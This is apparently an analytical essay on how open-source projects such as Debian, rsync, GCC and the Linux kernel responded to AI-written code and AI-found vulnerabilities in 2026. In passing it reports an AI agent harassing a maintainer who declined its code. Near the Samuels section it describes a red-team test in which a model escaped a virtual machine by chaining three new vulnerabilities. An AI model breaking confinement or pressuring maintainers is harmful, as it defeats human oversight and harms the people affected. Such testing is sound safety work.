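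Projects that accept AI-written code commonly require contributors to disclose it, usually by adding a line such as "Assisted-By:" to the commit message. A reviewer can see from this line that AI was involved, but not what the contributor asked for or how carefully anyone checked the answer. Disclosure can also hurt honest contributors. Fieldhaven could count Claude's commits to rsync only because Tridgell had labelled them, and other maintainers who saw the abuse he received have a reason to leave the label off.

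### Debian's vote

Debian's volunteers build an operating system out of software from thousands of other projects. In February 2026 one developer proposed that work produced with an AI model could be no freer than the model itself, which would have kept most AI-assisted code out of Debian's main collection. Someone replied in the mailing-list discussion *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) that the rule would exclude the Linux kernel, Python and LLVM.

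Debian's formal debate began on 23 July and produced eight proposals. Developers ranked them, along with "none of the above", in a vote from 15 to 28 August. Debian compares every pair of options, and an option that beats each of the others wins. Each proposal needed a majority over "none of the above", and the proposed ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed Debian's founding Social Contract. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the full texts and results.

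| Proposal | Main rule | Preferred to "none of the above" | "None of the above" preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban through the Social Contract | No AI-assisted work made for Debian | 144 | 257 |
| Reject LLMs as far as practical | Avoid LLMs, disclose any use, write all messages without them | 176 | 230 |
| Debian is created by humans | AI may help with research, but nobody may submit its output | 213 | 192 |
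| Climate destruction is a deal-breaker | Condemn LLM use without banning it | 225 | 176 |
| Accept AI for Debian work | Submitters take responsibility and should label AI-assisted work | 259 | 146 |
| Allow AI with conditions | Similar, plus discussion before bulk changes | 267 | 139 |
| A cautious approach | Avoid AI where practical, disclosure voluntary | 276 | 133 |
| Responsible use | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI, disclosure voluntary | 281 | 126 |

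"Responsible use" won. Voters preferred it to its closest rival, "Allow AI with conditions", by 203 votes to 148, and to the ban by 287 to 115.

Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that reviewers still can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a change, and nobody has to tell them. Antoine Le Gonidec, who had backed four of the more restrictive proposals, resigned in protest. It's FOSS quotes his view that a "neutral stance" in the face of fascism is collaboration. Hertzog (2026), in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, found it hard to decide how to vote and was glad that the ballot was secret.

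Even under the ban, Debian could have shipped rsync 3.5.0 and other software containing AI-written code, because the ban exempted upstream projects and their security fixes.

### The reviewing burden

Critics object that AI saves contributors time by shifting work to other people. "Debian is created by humans", a proposal by Debian developers, argues that this imbalance erodes trust between volunteers. Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, recounts an extreme case from February, in which an AI agent harassed the maintainer Scott Shambaugh after he declined to merge its code.

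The best reply is that projects should judge whether contributors have checked their code, whatever tool they used. LLVM's standard response follows this principle and lets a maintainer push back in seconds. A maintainer who uses AI on their own project, as Tridgell did, also isn't asking a stranger to review the code.

This reply works better for maintainers than for newcomers. Somebody still has to read enough of a stranger's change to see that it isn't worth finishing. A ban would let the reviewer stop sooner only if the contributor admitted using AI or the code made it obvious. People who send slop are probably the least likely to obey a ban, so it would mostly affect conscientious contributors.

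### Copyright and licences

LLMs are trained on code under many licences. It is unclear whether anyone owns their output and whether the licences of that code apply to it. The Debian developers who proposed the ban pointed out that Debian already rejects human work with unclear copyright, and saw no reason to make an exception for LLMs.

Supporters of "Responsible use" took no position on the law and left contributors to avoid material whose legal status they can't reasonably justify. That is hard when a model's answer doesn't come with its sources. The practical reply from February, that a distribution without the Linux kernel or Python would be useless, is more persuasive.

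But that only shows that a strict rule would be impractical for Debian, and the legal risk could still be real. If a court ruled against AI-generated code, projects would need to find and replace it. Labels would make this much easier, which is a good argument for compulsory disclosure and a weakness in the option Debian chose.

### Code quality

A model can produce code that looks right but is wrong. At Debian, supporters of a ban expected models to mix packaging conventions from different decades, because the rules have changed and old examples are still around. An experienced developer might notice, but a beginner wouldn't know what to fix.

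Supporters of AI reply that projects should hold all code to the same standard and rely on review and tests. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes Willison's version of this argument, that code a person has reviewed and tested and can explain is "not vibe coding, it's software development". The essay warns that the line between the two has been shifting very quickly.

1Password's test of unsupervised patches supports the case for review, but expert reviewers still missed regressions in both Patch the Planet and rsync. AI also gives them more to review. Tridgell responded sensibly by expanding the tests and recruiting more people to try each release.

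### Skills and new contributors

Open-source projects count on beginners to become maintainers. Supporters of Debian's ban feared that newcomers who depended on LLMs wouldn't learn how packaging works and so couldn't replace a developer who burned out. Rust's teams had a similar concern and wanted to protect their "shared social and technical understanding" of the project.

Projects can answer this by requiring contributors to understand what they submit. Three of Debian's proposals, including the winner, require this, and reviewers can test it by asking questions. Rust's rule goes further by encouraging people to use an LLM to study the code. A beginner may well learn an unfamiliar project faster with an LLM's explanations than without any.

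Neither side offered much evidence. The damage would also take years to appear, since a shortage of skilled successors may not become apparent until a project's current maintainers leave. Technical improvements in models do less to resolve this objection than the other four, and may even worsen the shortage by removing the small tasks on which beginners used to practise.

### Ethical objections to AI companies

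Some developers would refuse AI-written code even if it were flawless. Debian's restrictive proposals include accusations that AI companies exploit authors, damage the environment and overload public websites by copying their contents for training. Automated copying has made parts of Debian's own infrastructure unreachable. According to LWN's *Leading items*, too many projects are "reeling from scraperbot attacks".

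The supporters of the climate proposal condemned the use of LLMs but not the people who use them. They also rejected the common defense that other activities do more harm, rightly arguing that harm elsewhere doesn't excuse adding to it.

A better reply is that refusing AI can also harm users. If a volunteer can repair more vulnerabilities with AI, a project that forbids it may leave people exposed for longer, and attackers won't follow the ban. The supporters of "Accept AI for Debian work" added that a ban would be unenforceable and counterproductive. These arguments are strong for urgent security fixes but much weaker for optional features. They also can't persuade someone who thinks it's wrong to support AI companies at all, so projects with such members will probably stay divided however good the tools become.

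### How polarised opinion is

Survey results vary with the question. Sibaud reports that 60% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey were favourable towards AI, 20% were unfavourable and the rest were unsure or indifferent. Yet only 33% trusted AI and 46% distrusted it, so quite a few respondents evidently favour tools they don't trust. Opinion was evenly divided between positive and negative in the 2026 *State of Devs* survey. Both were online surveys of developers who chose to respond, many of whom may never have maintained an open-source project.

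Debian's ballot is better evidence about open source because developers voted in secret on rules for their own work. But only 425 of the 1,045 eligible developers (41%) took part, according to Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026), and Debian is just one project, with an unusually strong interest in licences.

Of the voters who expressed a preference between "Responsible use", which would permit AI-written contributions, and "Debian is created by humans", which would forbid them, a large minority (29%) chose the ban. But at least 69 of the 425 voters must have found both options acceptable, because 281 preferred "Responsible use" to "none of the above" and 213 preferred the ban to "none of the above", a total of 494.

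The best-known project policies also fall mostly between the extremes. GCC has a strict rule with exceptions, Rust limits AI-written code to an experiment, and LLVM accepts it if it is worth the reviewers' time. Flathub and Zig are closer to a complete ban, while Torvalds opposes any ban on AI code in Linux. These are prominent projects that chose to put their positions in writing, so they can't show how common each position is among the many small projects that may have no policy.

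People disagree sharply about whether AI companies deserve support, but much less about whether someone needs to understand and take responsibility for the code. The rsync thread made the division look wider than it is because it attracted people angry enough to comment. Debian's secret ballot also counted developers who would have stayed out of such an argument.

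## What Samuels said about the "two wolves" and the future

In the published description of "The Two Wolves", Bennett promises an "unexpected dichotomy" behind the polarised response to LLMs, but he doesn't say what the two wolves are or give any of Samuels's reasons or predictions. He tells people to watch the episode to find out.

The title presumably alludes to a popular parable in which two wolves fight inside a person and the one that is fed wins. The parable could describe either a developer who is ambivalent about AI or a community split into two hostile camps, so it's unclear from the allusion alone which Samuels meant.

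His earlier work doesn't settle it either. His posts for Trail of Bits up to July 2026 are about security and tools, not arguments among developers. The firm's *Conference talks & presentations* lists him as speaking in 2025 about how cryptocurrency exchanges can store their money more safely and about connecting LLMs to Slither.

### Predictions in the zlib report

The zlib field report, which Trail of Bits lists among Samuels's publications, contains predictions. It uses "we" throughout, so they are the firm's predictions as much as his.

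Samuels writes that models like GPT-5.5-Cyber "will soon create a firehose of bug reports", with no hedge except the vague "soon". The forecast was late for curl, which had stopped accepting security reports the day before. Ten days earlier, Trail of Bits had already announced that such models "are producing a firehose of security findings". The prediction makes more sense if it refers to when everyone, not only OpenAI's vetted users, has a model that good.

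The report opens with the claim that the expertise barrier for attackers "is gone", but a later passage describes it as "mostly gone now", which is easier to defend.

Its last prediction is that "the advantage goes to whoever finds the bugs and fixes them first". Trail of Bits reasons that any new ability that helps defenders find bugs is "just as available to an attacker", so defenders have to find the bugs first. But access wasn't equal in July, when OpenAI was still restricting GPT-5.5-Cyber. Such a restriction gives defenders a head start until somebody releases a comparable model without one.

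Fixing the bugs is the harder part of the prediction. An attacker needs only one bug that still works, while a defender has to find it, repair it and get the repair to people like the hotel company with the forgotten check-in screens. By November two-thirds of the issues in Patch the Planet still had no patch, so finding bugs first hadn't yet given those projects much of an advantage.

The report also leaves open what else the new models will try when someone gives them a goal and lets them work unsupervised. A later field report from the programme gives one example. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that engineers use to confine an agent, and it got out three times. The third time, it found three previously unknown vulnerabilities on its own and combined them into a working attack. The model chose only the method, since the engineers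 had asked it to escape. Still, a virtual machine may not confine an agent left running overnight on a project's code.

### Three ways to divide the two sides

Several divisions could explain why people in open source react so differently to the same tools. Three are specific enough to test: whether people use the tools to find bugs or to write code, whether they see code as a craft or as a means to an end, and whether the tools save them time or take it up. Bennett's description doesn't link Samuels to any of these.

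A maintainer can check a bug report and then forget it. If Ana opens the sample invitation and minical doesn't crash, she closes the report. But code stays in the project, and somebody has to understand it years later. Someone could therefore welcome AI for finding bugs but not for writing code. Rust's policy is close to this. Contributors may analyse code with an LLM but may submit AI-written code only within a narrow experiment. Curl's experience in 2025 is a difficulty for this position, because false bug reports caused most of the anger there.

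The programmer Les Orchard, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the divide existed before AI. He distinguishes "craft-lovers" from "make-it-go people". Both used to write code by hand, with the same editors and pull requests, so nobody could see that they wanted different things from the work. Their motives are visible now because developers can choose between directing a machine that writes the code and insisting on writing it by hand.

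This is an appealing explanation of why colleagues who had got on for years suddenly disagreed, but it is hard to test because Orchard infers people's motives from their choices. A Debian developer who refuses LLMs because of their effect on the climate makes the same choice as someone who loves the craft, but may not care much about craft.

The explanation based on time has the most supporters among people who run projects. Sam Saffron of the forum software Discourse made this argument early, in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* (2025). Saffron calls it "genuinely useful" that AI assistants can generate hundreds of lines in minutes, but says reviewing those lines takes a lot of time. Frenck, who writes about the home-automation project Home Assistant, says AI accelerated the burden on maintainers but didn't create it.

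In December 2026 people were still making the same argument, even though AI models had improved enormously since Saffron's post. DWeb (2026) quotes Isaac Schlueter as saying at a meetup on protecting open source that the cost of creating code "has essentially dropped to zero" while the cost of reviewing, integrating and evaluating it hasn't dropped at all. The second claim is probably too strong. Willison has a model pick out the pull requests worth reading, and rclone's maintainer uses one to sort reports, so some of the reviewing now takes less work for people who are willing to use AI for it.

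Red Hat, a company that sells support for open-source software, is trying to shift some of the burden back to contributors. In RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), a video that Red Hat sponsored, Brian Proffitt describes "human speed bumps" that his teams are adding to projects. Anyone opening a pull request sees a form with questions about whether they used AI and what they told it to do.

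The prompt could save a reviewer time. If someone sent Ana a patch and the prompt was "stop minical crashing on this file", she would know to check whether the patch handled other files. She wouldn't learn that from an "Assisted-By:" line. But contributors can leave the question blank or make up an answer, and a long session with an agent may contain dozens of prompts.

### Time, and whether it was well spent

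Maintainers can gain time from AI too, by using it on their own work, even if they lose some of that time to other people's use of it. In *Why Open Source Maintainers Thrive in the LLM Era*, McQuaid (2025) describes using three AI tools every day. He has worked in open source for 20 years and maintains Homebrew, a popular program for installing other software. His post dates from June 2025, before the worst of the flood, and he also runs a company, so he isn't typical.

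On this account, one person could easily have both reactions to AI. Saffron finds generated code useful when he asks for it and a burden when strangers send it. Torvalds has a love-hate relationship with AI for much the same reason.

Lost time alone still doesn't explain Stenberg's attitude toward AI. In the spring of 2026 he was spending more time on security reports than ever before, yet he was more positive about AI than he had been a year earlier.

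The invented project with three people checking each report suggests why he wasn't. The team spent twice as many hours a week checking reports during the flood of real ones as during the flood of false ones. But it found a real vulnerability for every 18 hours of checking instead of every 60, which is more than three times the rate.

LLVM took its idea of "extractive" contributions from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. Under the definition, which Willison reproduces, a contribution is extractive if the effort of reviewing and merging it outweighs its benefit to the project's producers. So a long list of bugs can take up days of a maintainer's time without being extractive, if it benefits the project enough. Stenberg called one such list, which Joshua Rogers had compiled with AI tools, "Actually truly awesome findings", although most of the bugs were small.

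For security work, the definition also needs to count benefits to a project's users, because they get most of the benefit from a repaired vulnerability. Stenberg plainly counts his users, as most conscientious maintainers probably do. With that change, the three explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Bug report found with AI | Stranger's AI-written patch | Maintainer's own AI-written code |
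|---|---|---|---|
| Finding against writing | Acceptable | Objectionable | Objectionable |
| Craft against means | Acceptable if a person still writes the fix | Objectionable to craft-lovers | Objectionable to craft-lovers |
| Time gained against time lost | Acceptable if worth the checking | Acceptable if worth the checking | Acceptable unless it causes work for others |

### rsync

The people who forked rsync objected to Claude writing code, and they didn't need to take a position on researchers who use AI to look for flaws. One fork starts just before the first commit that obviously involved an LLM.

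The two activities depend on each other. More searching finds more vulnerabilities, and someone has to write the fixes. Tridgell used Claude while dealing with many reports that other people had sent him. A developer who accepts the reports but rejects AI-assisted fixes has to find another programmer or leave the vulnerabilities open. The forks from version 3.4.1 began with six known vulnerabilities.

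Tests also don't fit neatly into this division, because a test is code whose purpose is to find bugs. Tridgell relied partly on this in his defence, stressing that Claude had done the grunt work on his test suite. The commenter mort96 replied that Claude had also co-written ordinary code, apparently considering that more serious.

Lost time explains the reaction of users whose backups broke, since they lost hours while Tridgell saved them. It doesn't explain why DeVault called rsync "slop" in March, two months before the release that caused the trouble. Nor does it explain why anyone would start a fork, which takes a lot of unpaid work, to avoid code that someone else has already written and tested.

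A love of craft might explain both of those, but dividing people that way puts others in the wrong camps. Tridgell co-created rsync, designed its new tests and reviewed every part of them himself, so he seems to care about craft, even if he would rather be sailing. Many of his critics were make-it-go people about rsync. They wanted their backups to run without having to think about how, and they were angry at Claude because it had apparently stopped rsync from working.

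The rsync dispute probably combined two largely unrelated complaints. Some people had a broken backup, and others objected to Claude's involvement whether or not anything broke. Version 3.4.4 could satisfy the first group by fixing the regressions, but not the second.

### GCC's ban

GCC declines significant contributions that contain LLM output, and none of the three divisions explains why. Its stated concern is copyright.

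GCC's policy still allows AI-generated test cases, so it seems to fit the distinction between using AI to find bugs and using it to write code. But legal concerns could also explain the policy, because neither bug reports nor tests become part of the compiler.

GCC's refusal of LLM code that a person has rewritten by hand is a better test. Rewriting should satisfy people who value craft, and it should help reviewers who are short of time because the contributor has gone through every line. GCC still refuses the rewritten code because it derives from the model's version.

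The length limit doesn't reflect how long a change takes to review either. GCC's maintainers may accept a 12-line AI-written change that takes them an hour to understand, but they have to decline a 40-line one that they could check in five minutes. A project worried mainly about reviewers' time would write a policy like LLVM's.

Debian's proposed bans are harder to classify because their supporters gave several reasons. The complaint about extra work for reviewers fits the explanation based on time, but the objections to AI companies fit none of the three explanations. A voter could rank a ban highly for just one of those reasons, and the ballot doesn't record which.

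### Maintainers who want reports without patches

Go's maintainers come closest in Patch the Planet to welcoming AI's bug reports but not its patches. They asked Trail of Bits for reports only. Stenberg is a less clear example, because he didn't say who should write the fixes when he praised Rogers's findings.

Go fits the division between finding and writing, but so would a project whose maintainers cared only about time. Suppose Ana needs two hours to write and test her own fix for minical. A stranger's three-line patch takes her half an hour to review, so accepting it saves her an hour and a half. Another stranger rewrites the whole file reader in 300 lines, which would take her four hours to review. She would do better to keep the report, ignore the patch and write the fix herself. The calculation is the same whether a person or a model wrote the 300 lines.

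Trust changes these figures, since Ana might spend one hour on the long patch if she knew the engineer's work and the engineer had already tested the patch. Two maintainers in the programme praised work that engineers had done with a great deal of help from AI. One wrote on Trail of Bits' page for such comments that it was "quite a joy" to hand over triage and patch preparation to an experienced cryptography reviewer. The other liked that the reports lacked the "excessive verbiage, noise, and overconfidence" of LLM-based ones.

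Projects had merged 472 of the programme's patches by November. The maintainers who merged them evidently accept AI for writing code as well as finding bugs. They had agreed to take part in a programme that offers AI-assisted patches, so probably few of them would limit AI to finding bugs. Even so, the number seriously weakens any claim that maintainers in general would set that limit. It fits much better with the idea that they accept AI-written code when someone else has done most of the checking.

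Some people who prefer reports may still care about craft. The maintainers of aiohttp wrote all eight fixes themselves, and perhaps they enjoyed it. They also knew the code well enough to work fast, so writing the fixes may have been quicker than explaining to an outsider how they wanted them done.

Maintainers' responses to small patches would help to tell the explanations apart. A maintainer who wants to save time would probably take a three-line fix and decline a 300-line one, while one who objects to AI as an author, or who enjoys writing the fix, would probably decline both. Willison merges some AI-assisted pull requests and replaces others with his own fix, so he seems to decide case by case what is worth his time. Go asked people not to send patches of any size, which is slight evidence for the other explanations, but a large project may just find a single rule easier to run.

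## Forecasts for open source and the evidence of autumn 2026

Some developers expect projects to shut outsiders out, either by hiding their code or by refusing all patches, because AI makes open code easier to copy and attack. Isaac Schlueter, who created the JavaScript package manager npm, and Jason Brooks of Red Hat instead emphasise that projects are limited by the time people need to review and accept changes. Trail of Bits is more hopeful, arguing that AI makes it practical to do maintenance that nobody had time for. It published figures to support this in November 2026.

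### Hiding the code

Cal.com, a scheduling software company known as an open alternative to the commercial service Calendly, closed its source in April 2026. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) reports the company's argument that publishing code that AI can scan for flaws gives attackers "the blueprints to the vault". The company left a smaller version available under the permissive MIT licence, without the features for teams, automated workflows and single sign-on.

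The danger is real, since an AI model with access to zlib's source code set up a productive bug-hunting campaign in less than a day. But hiding the code also keeps out people who look for bugs to report them, and by January curl had benefited from more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports. Cal.com also can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, so attackers can still study any old code that remains in the product. The forum-software company Discourse disagreed with Cal.com a few days later and kept its code open.

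Cal.com also had a business to protect. Bleasel, a software developer, thinks copying by AI most threatens companies that offer a cheaper, open version of an existing product, and he counts Cal.com among them. Closing the source makes such copying harder, whether or not it improves security.

tldraw, which makes a drawing tool for web pages, raised the problem of copying directly. In February it floated moving its tests into a private repository, for fear that someone would use them to rebuild the program with an AI agent. A good set of tests describes in detail what a program should do. One of minical's tests might contain an invitation with an overlong title and require the library to reject it, while another might check that an ordinary invitation produces the right date. An agent with a few thousand such tests could write a new calendar library and keep correcting it until it passed them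 all, without copying a line of Ana's code.

Steve Ruiz of tldraw later said the proposal was mostly a joke, and tldraw never moved the tests. But the method works. In October, agents run by the developer Theo Browne translated the compiler for the programming language TypeScript from Go into Rust, and the new version passes nearly all of the compiler's conformance tests. An employee of the database company Neon rebuilt its web console with AI in about half a day, for around $100.

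Licences may not protect much against this, because they cover code and a rebuild copies only behaviour. The test case so far is chardet, a Python library that detects which character encoding a text file uses. In March its maintainer rewrote it with Claude and changed its licence from the LGPL to the much looser MIT licence. The LGPL requires people who distribute a modified version to share their changes. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that this wasn't a "clean-room" rewrite, meaning one by people who have never seen the original code. Richard Fontana, an open-source lawyer, saw no basis for keeping the LGPL. No court has ruled on the dispute.

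### Bleasel's reply

Bleasel thinks people who worry about copying have misunderstood what open source sells, since anyone could always copy the code for free. In his view, the value came from being able to inspect and repair the code yourself, the community, a hosted version that saves customers from running it themselves, and maintainers who had spent years on the problem.

His best evidence is what AI companies have bought. Anthropic acquired Bun, a tool for running JavaScript. Bun is free to copy under the MIT licence and, according to its creator, "makes $0 in revenue". OpenAI announced a deal for Astral, which makes open-source tools for Python programmers. Either buyer could have copied the code for free, so they were presumably paying for the people.

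Bleasel also describes Cloudflare's use of AI to rebuild Next.js, a framework for building websites. Vercel develops Next.js and makes its money by hosting sites built with it. In the first week after Cloudflare released its version, called vinext, Vercel reported seven vulnerabilities in it. The security company Hacktron found 24, including one that leaked a visitor's session to another visitor. Vercel had an interest in finding fault with a competitor, but Hacktron's larger count supports the point that a rebuild doesn't inherit the original's years of review.

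Cloudflare has since released version 1.0 of vinext, and its agents follow the changes to Next.js every day. Bleasel takes this as a sign that the copy still depends on the original team. But Cloudflare now recommends vinext as the default way to run Next.js sites on its hosting service, so Vercel pays for much of the development while a competitor uses the results to attract hosting customers.

His argument therefore works better for volunteers than for companies. Ana loses no income if somebody rebuilds minical. A company that relied on its licence to hold off competitors has a problem, and Bleasel agrees that he "wouldn't count on it for much longer". Still, one closure and a proposal that was mostly a joke are weak evidence that open source projects in general will hide their code.

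### Keeping the code open and refusing changes

Bleasel also reports that a growing number of maintainers no longer accept any pull requests. This is a much smaller retreat, because anyone may still inspect the code, copy it and change their own copy.

AI makes that last freedom more useful. Bleasel reports that Willison argues LLMs finally make it practical for ordinary users to modify the software they run. If Ana refused all outside patches, the mail program's developers could have an agent add the feature they wanted to their own copy of minical. They would then have to carry the change into every new version, or stay on an old one and miss Ana's security fixes. If Ana merged their pull request, she would take on the work of maintaining the change, which is why she might refuse.

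Outsiders usually become maintainers by contributing patches, so a project that saves its maintainers' time by refusing patches may also end up with no one to replace them.

### The cost of getting code accepted

RedMonk interviewed Brooks and Brian Proffitt together in September. Brooks argues, much as Schlueter did at the meetup DWeb recorded, that getting another person to accept code still takes a lot of effort, even if writing it takes almost none.

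Brooks argues that projects can still rely on the person behind a contribution. Even if an agent writes the patch, somebody started the agent, and "somebody is always paying the token bill". (AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text.) He says projects such as Fedora, a version of Linux that Red Hat sponsors, therefore continue to hold that person responsible. Maintainers can also still legitimately reject a pull request, however easy the code was to write.

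Avery Pennarun of the networking company Tailscale also thinks review may soon be the bottleneck, but he expects AI to fix that too. He gave this view in his blog post *open source in the agentic era* (apenwarr, 2026), when introducing his conversation with the chief executive of Cal.com. Proffitt takes a position in between, expecting projects to eventually combine human checks with agents that review code in bulk.

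System administrators have already had to give up some of their reviewing. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that the kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days in July. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, said it was becoming impractical to assess and patch each one separately. He suggested that organisations could instead update all their machines every week, or concentrate on critical problems as they emerge. But he acknowledged that contracts and slow testing procedures often make weekly updates difficult for large organisations.

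A July post archived by Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, describes another attempt at sorting bugs with AI, in which Claude examined a batch of kernel CVEs. Each CVE went through increasingly intensive stages of analysis until one settled it. The bugs it picked out included two that an attacker could reach in a default installation, although the analysis didn't find a way to use either to take full control of the machine.

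That shows AI can take over some of the reading. But an administrator's decision is easier to delegate than a maintainer's, because wrongly dismissing a CVE exposes one organisation, while merging a bad patch affects everyone who installs the next version. Schlueter and Brooks are therefore more convincing about accepting code than about evaluating it.

### The backlog of missing fixes

Ana backported her fix to version 2 of minical along with the main release, but many maintainers never backport their fixes. The work is tedious and earns little credit. Dave Chinner, who develops the XFS file system for Linux, called it "effectively a full time job" in 2018.

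The missing backports matter because few people run the newest software versions. According to Trail of Bits, about 95% of Ubuntu installations are long-term support releases. About 96% of the recently installed kernels in Debian's usage statistics come from older stable series.

Kernel developers maintain several of these older versions as "stable branches". For each branch, Trail of Bits counted the CVEs that developers had fixed in a newer branch but not in that one, as of 18 September 2026.

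| Stable branch | CVEs without a fix | Share with a severity score | High or critical (share of those scored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.10 | 2,006 | 55.8% | 213 (19.0%) |
| 5.15 | 1,889 | 51.5% | 195 (20.0%) |
| 6.1 | 1,329 | 43.9% | 99 (17.0%) |
| 6.6 | 1,012 | 35.6% | 65 (18.1%) |
| 6.12 | 686 | 22.3% | 21 (13.7%) |
| 6.18 | 337 | 15.1% | 3 (5.9%) |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count many CVEs more than once. A kernel CVE is also weak evidence of a serious problem. The Linux kernel documentation explains that developers assign CVE numbers as part of the normal stable release process, and almost any fix that affects security can receive one. Trail of Bits warns that the count is inexact and doesn't measure how many of the bugs an attacker could exploit.

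The records for other software are no more precise. Debian 13 listed 4,562 unfixed CVEs outside the kernel, and Ubuntu 26.04 listed 770. Ubuntu takes much of its software from Debian, so some of that difference probably comes from how the two projects keep their records.

A company could copy one missing fix into its own kernel, but the kernel's CVE team doesn't recommend or support this, as *Patch me if you can* (2025) notes. The alternative is to install each new release of a branch in full. That only works if somebody has added the fix to the branch, which is the job Trail of Bits took on.

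### How Trail of Bits backports a fix

The firm's engineers began by using Codex with GPT-5.6 to find existing fixes that would have worked in an older branch of the kernel without any changes, but that nobody had added. They compared this to finding money on the sidewalk. They asked the kernel's maintainers to apply the fixes, and the firm says the maintainers "graciously" did so.

The engineers then turned to fixes that needed adapting, starting with those easiest to check. An agent finds a missing fix, rewrites it for the older code and checks whether it depends on other changes that the branch lacks. It also runs tests, gathers evidence that the patch works and prepares the submission. An engineer reviews the result and sends it to the maintainers, who decide whether to apply it.

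In minical, for example, the version 3 fix might call a function that calculates how much memory is left. If Ana wrote that function after version 2, copying her three lines into version 2 would produce code that doesn't compile. The agent could copy the function too, or write the calculation directly into the fix. The engineer would have to check that the calculation is right for version 2, which might store the lengths differently.

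By 29 October the work had helped deliver fixes for 149 CVEs to stable kernels and several fixes to Fedora and Ubuntu packages. Trail of Bits estimates that a straightforward backport takes about 30 minutes of human attention and a more involved one around three hours. At those rates, the 149 fixes would have taken about 75 hours if all were straightforward and 447 if all were involved, or between two and eleven working weeks for one person. If 30 were involved and the rest straightforward, the total would be about 150 hours.

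The true figure could fall outside that range. Fixes that needed no adapting may have taken less than half an hour each, and Trail of Bits doesn't say how many of the 149 were like this. It also counts each CVE once, although a fix missing from four branches may need four different patches.

The estimates cover preparing and reviewing the patch, but not the initial setup for each project, regression testing, the maintainers' own time or the cost of running the models. Regression testing is an especially important omission because Trail of Bits had reported 21 regressions in its other patches for open-source projects twelve days before publishing these figures, and people often stay on an old version because they don't want anything to break.

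At the same rates, preparing all 2,006 fixes missing from the 5.10 branch would take one person between six months and three years. Three years is more likely, because the engineers did the easiest cases first. The same job would take about 16 years by hand if each fix took two full days. Even if the estimates are too low by half, a small team using AI could clear a backlog that was hopeless before.

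Backporting suits AI unusually well because developers have already confirmed the bug and agreed on a repair. The engineer has to check whether that repair works in another version of the code, which is easier than judging a stranger's idea. The 149 fixes are therefore good evidence that AI can help with neglected maintenance, but they don't show that it can replace the kind of review Schlueter and Brooks have in mind.

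### Fixes missing from the latest release

Users of the newest release can be missing fixes too. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviewed Nisimi, the principal security researcher at Orca Security, about what Nisimi calls "backport gaps". Nisimi looks for projects that have fixed a vulnerability in their main branch, where they develop the next version, but not in the version people install.

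For instance, Ana might merge her three-line fix into the code for version 4 of minical and forget to publish an update to version 3. Anyone who read the project's public history could then see the flaw and its fix, while every user still had the flaw.

The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Nisimi found the most serious cases easily because the description of the change contained a GitHub security advisory number. He blames the manual work that backporting requires. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to put new features first. Some projects have a label that is supposed to start an automatic backport, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails.

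Nisimi now scans for these gaps continuously and says his results are "in the thousands". Some of these may be false positives, for example when the released version never contained the faulty code, so there may not be thousands of vulnerabilities. But an attacker can run the same search without discovering anything new. This is good evidence for the prediction in Samuels's zlib report that the advantage goes to whoever finds and fixes bugs first.

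Fixes for even famous bugs can take weeks to reach users. Trail of Bits cites a critical, remotely exploitable flaw in the Linux code that handles internet connections. Distributions such as Ubuntu and Debian build their own kernels from the official code, and distribution kernels still lacked the fix weeks after the official code was repaired.

### Whether the kernel is catching up

Two days after the backporting report, OpenAI announced a much larger batch of new work for the kernel's maintainers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that finds vulnerabilities, tests whether they are real and writes patches. In one run, it found and confirmed 948 flaws that could let somebody with limited access to a Linux computer gain greater control, and wrote patches for them. OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws.

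Maintainers still have to review generated patches before accepting them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, 1Password researchers Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet concluded from their tests that highly automated systems were more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix them. OpenAI used a newer model, so its patches may well be better. But even at only half an hour each, reviewing 948 patches would take maintainers 474 hours.

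Linus Torvalds reported the first sign of relief in the same week. On 8 November, he announced a test version of the next kernel in *Linux 7.4-rc2* (Torvalds, 2026) and wrote that AI had again driven many of the fixes. He planned to stop mentioning it because people could take it for granted. The maintainer Alexei Starovoitov had told him that in bpf, the part of the kernel that runs small, checked programs, fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds wrote that this "sounds lovely if true" but that most other areas probably hadn't reached that point.

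This is roughly what Tarreau hoped for when he suggested that AI was clearing a long backlog of old bugs. It is one maintainer's impression of one part of the kernel, and the trend could reverse when a stronger model comes out, since OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. Still, it is the first indication from inside the kernel that maintainers can fix bugs faster than new ones are found.

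Distributions also have to deliver the fixes. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, has moved its stable updates to a two-week cycle because AI finds so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). That shortens the wait for people who install updates promptly but gives organisations with slow testing more updates to test.

### Who pays

The clearest public figures on paying maintainers come from the Open Source Pledge, an initiative by the software company Sentry. It asks companies to give $2,000 a year for every developer they employ, which they send directly to maintainers or foundations. In RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), Miricioiu, who started working on the pledge about two years earlier, said it had raised $7.2 million.

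A company with 50 developers would pay $100,000 a year, so the pledge can make a real difference to a small project. The total, equal to one year's contribution for 3,600 developers, is modest for an industry this size.

OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million in charges for using the model, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. The total was equal to a sixth of everything the pledge had raised. Finding, testing and patching a serious flaw for $1,270 is probably cheap, but that figure doesn't include paying anyone to review the patch.

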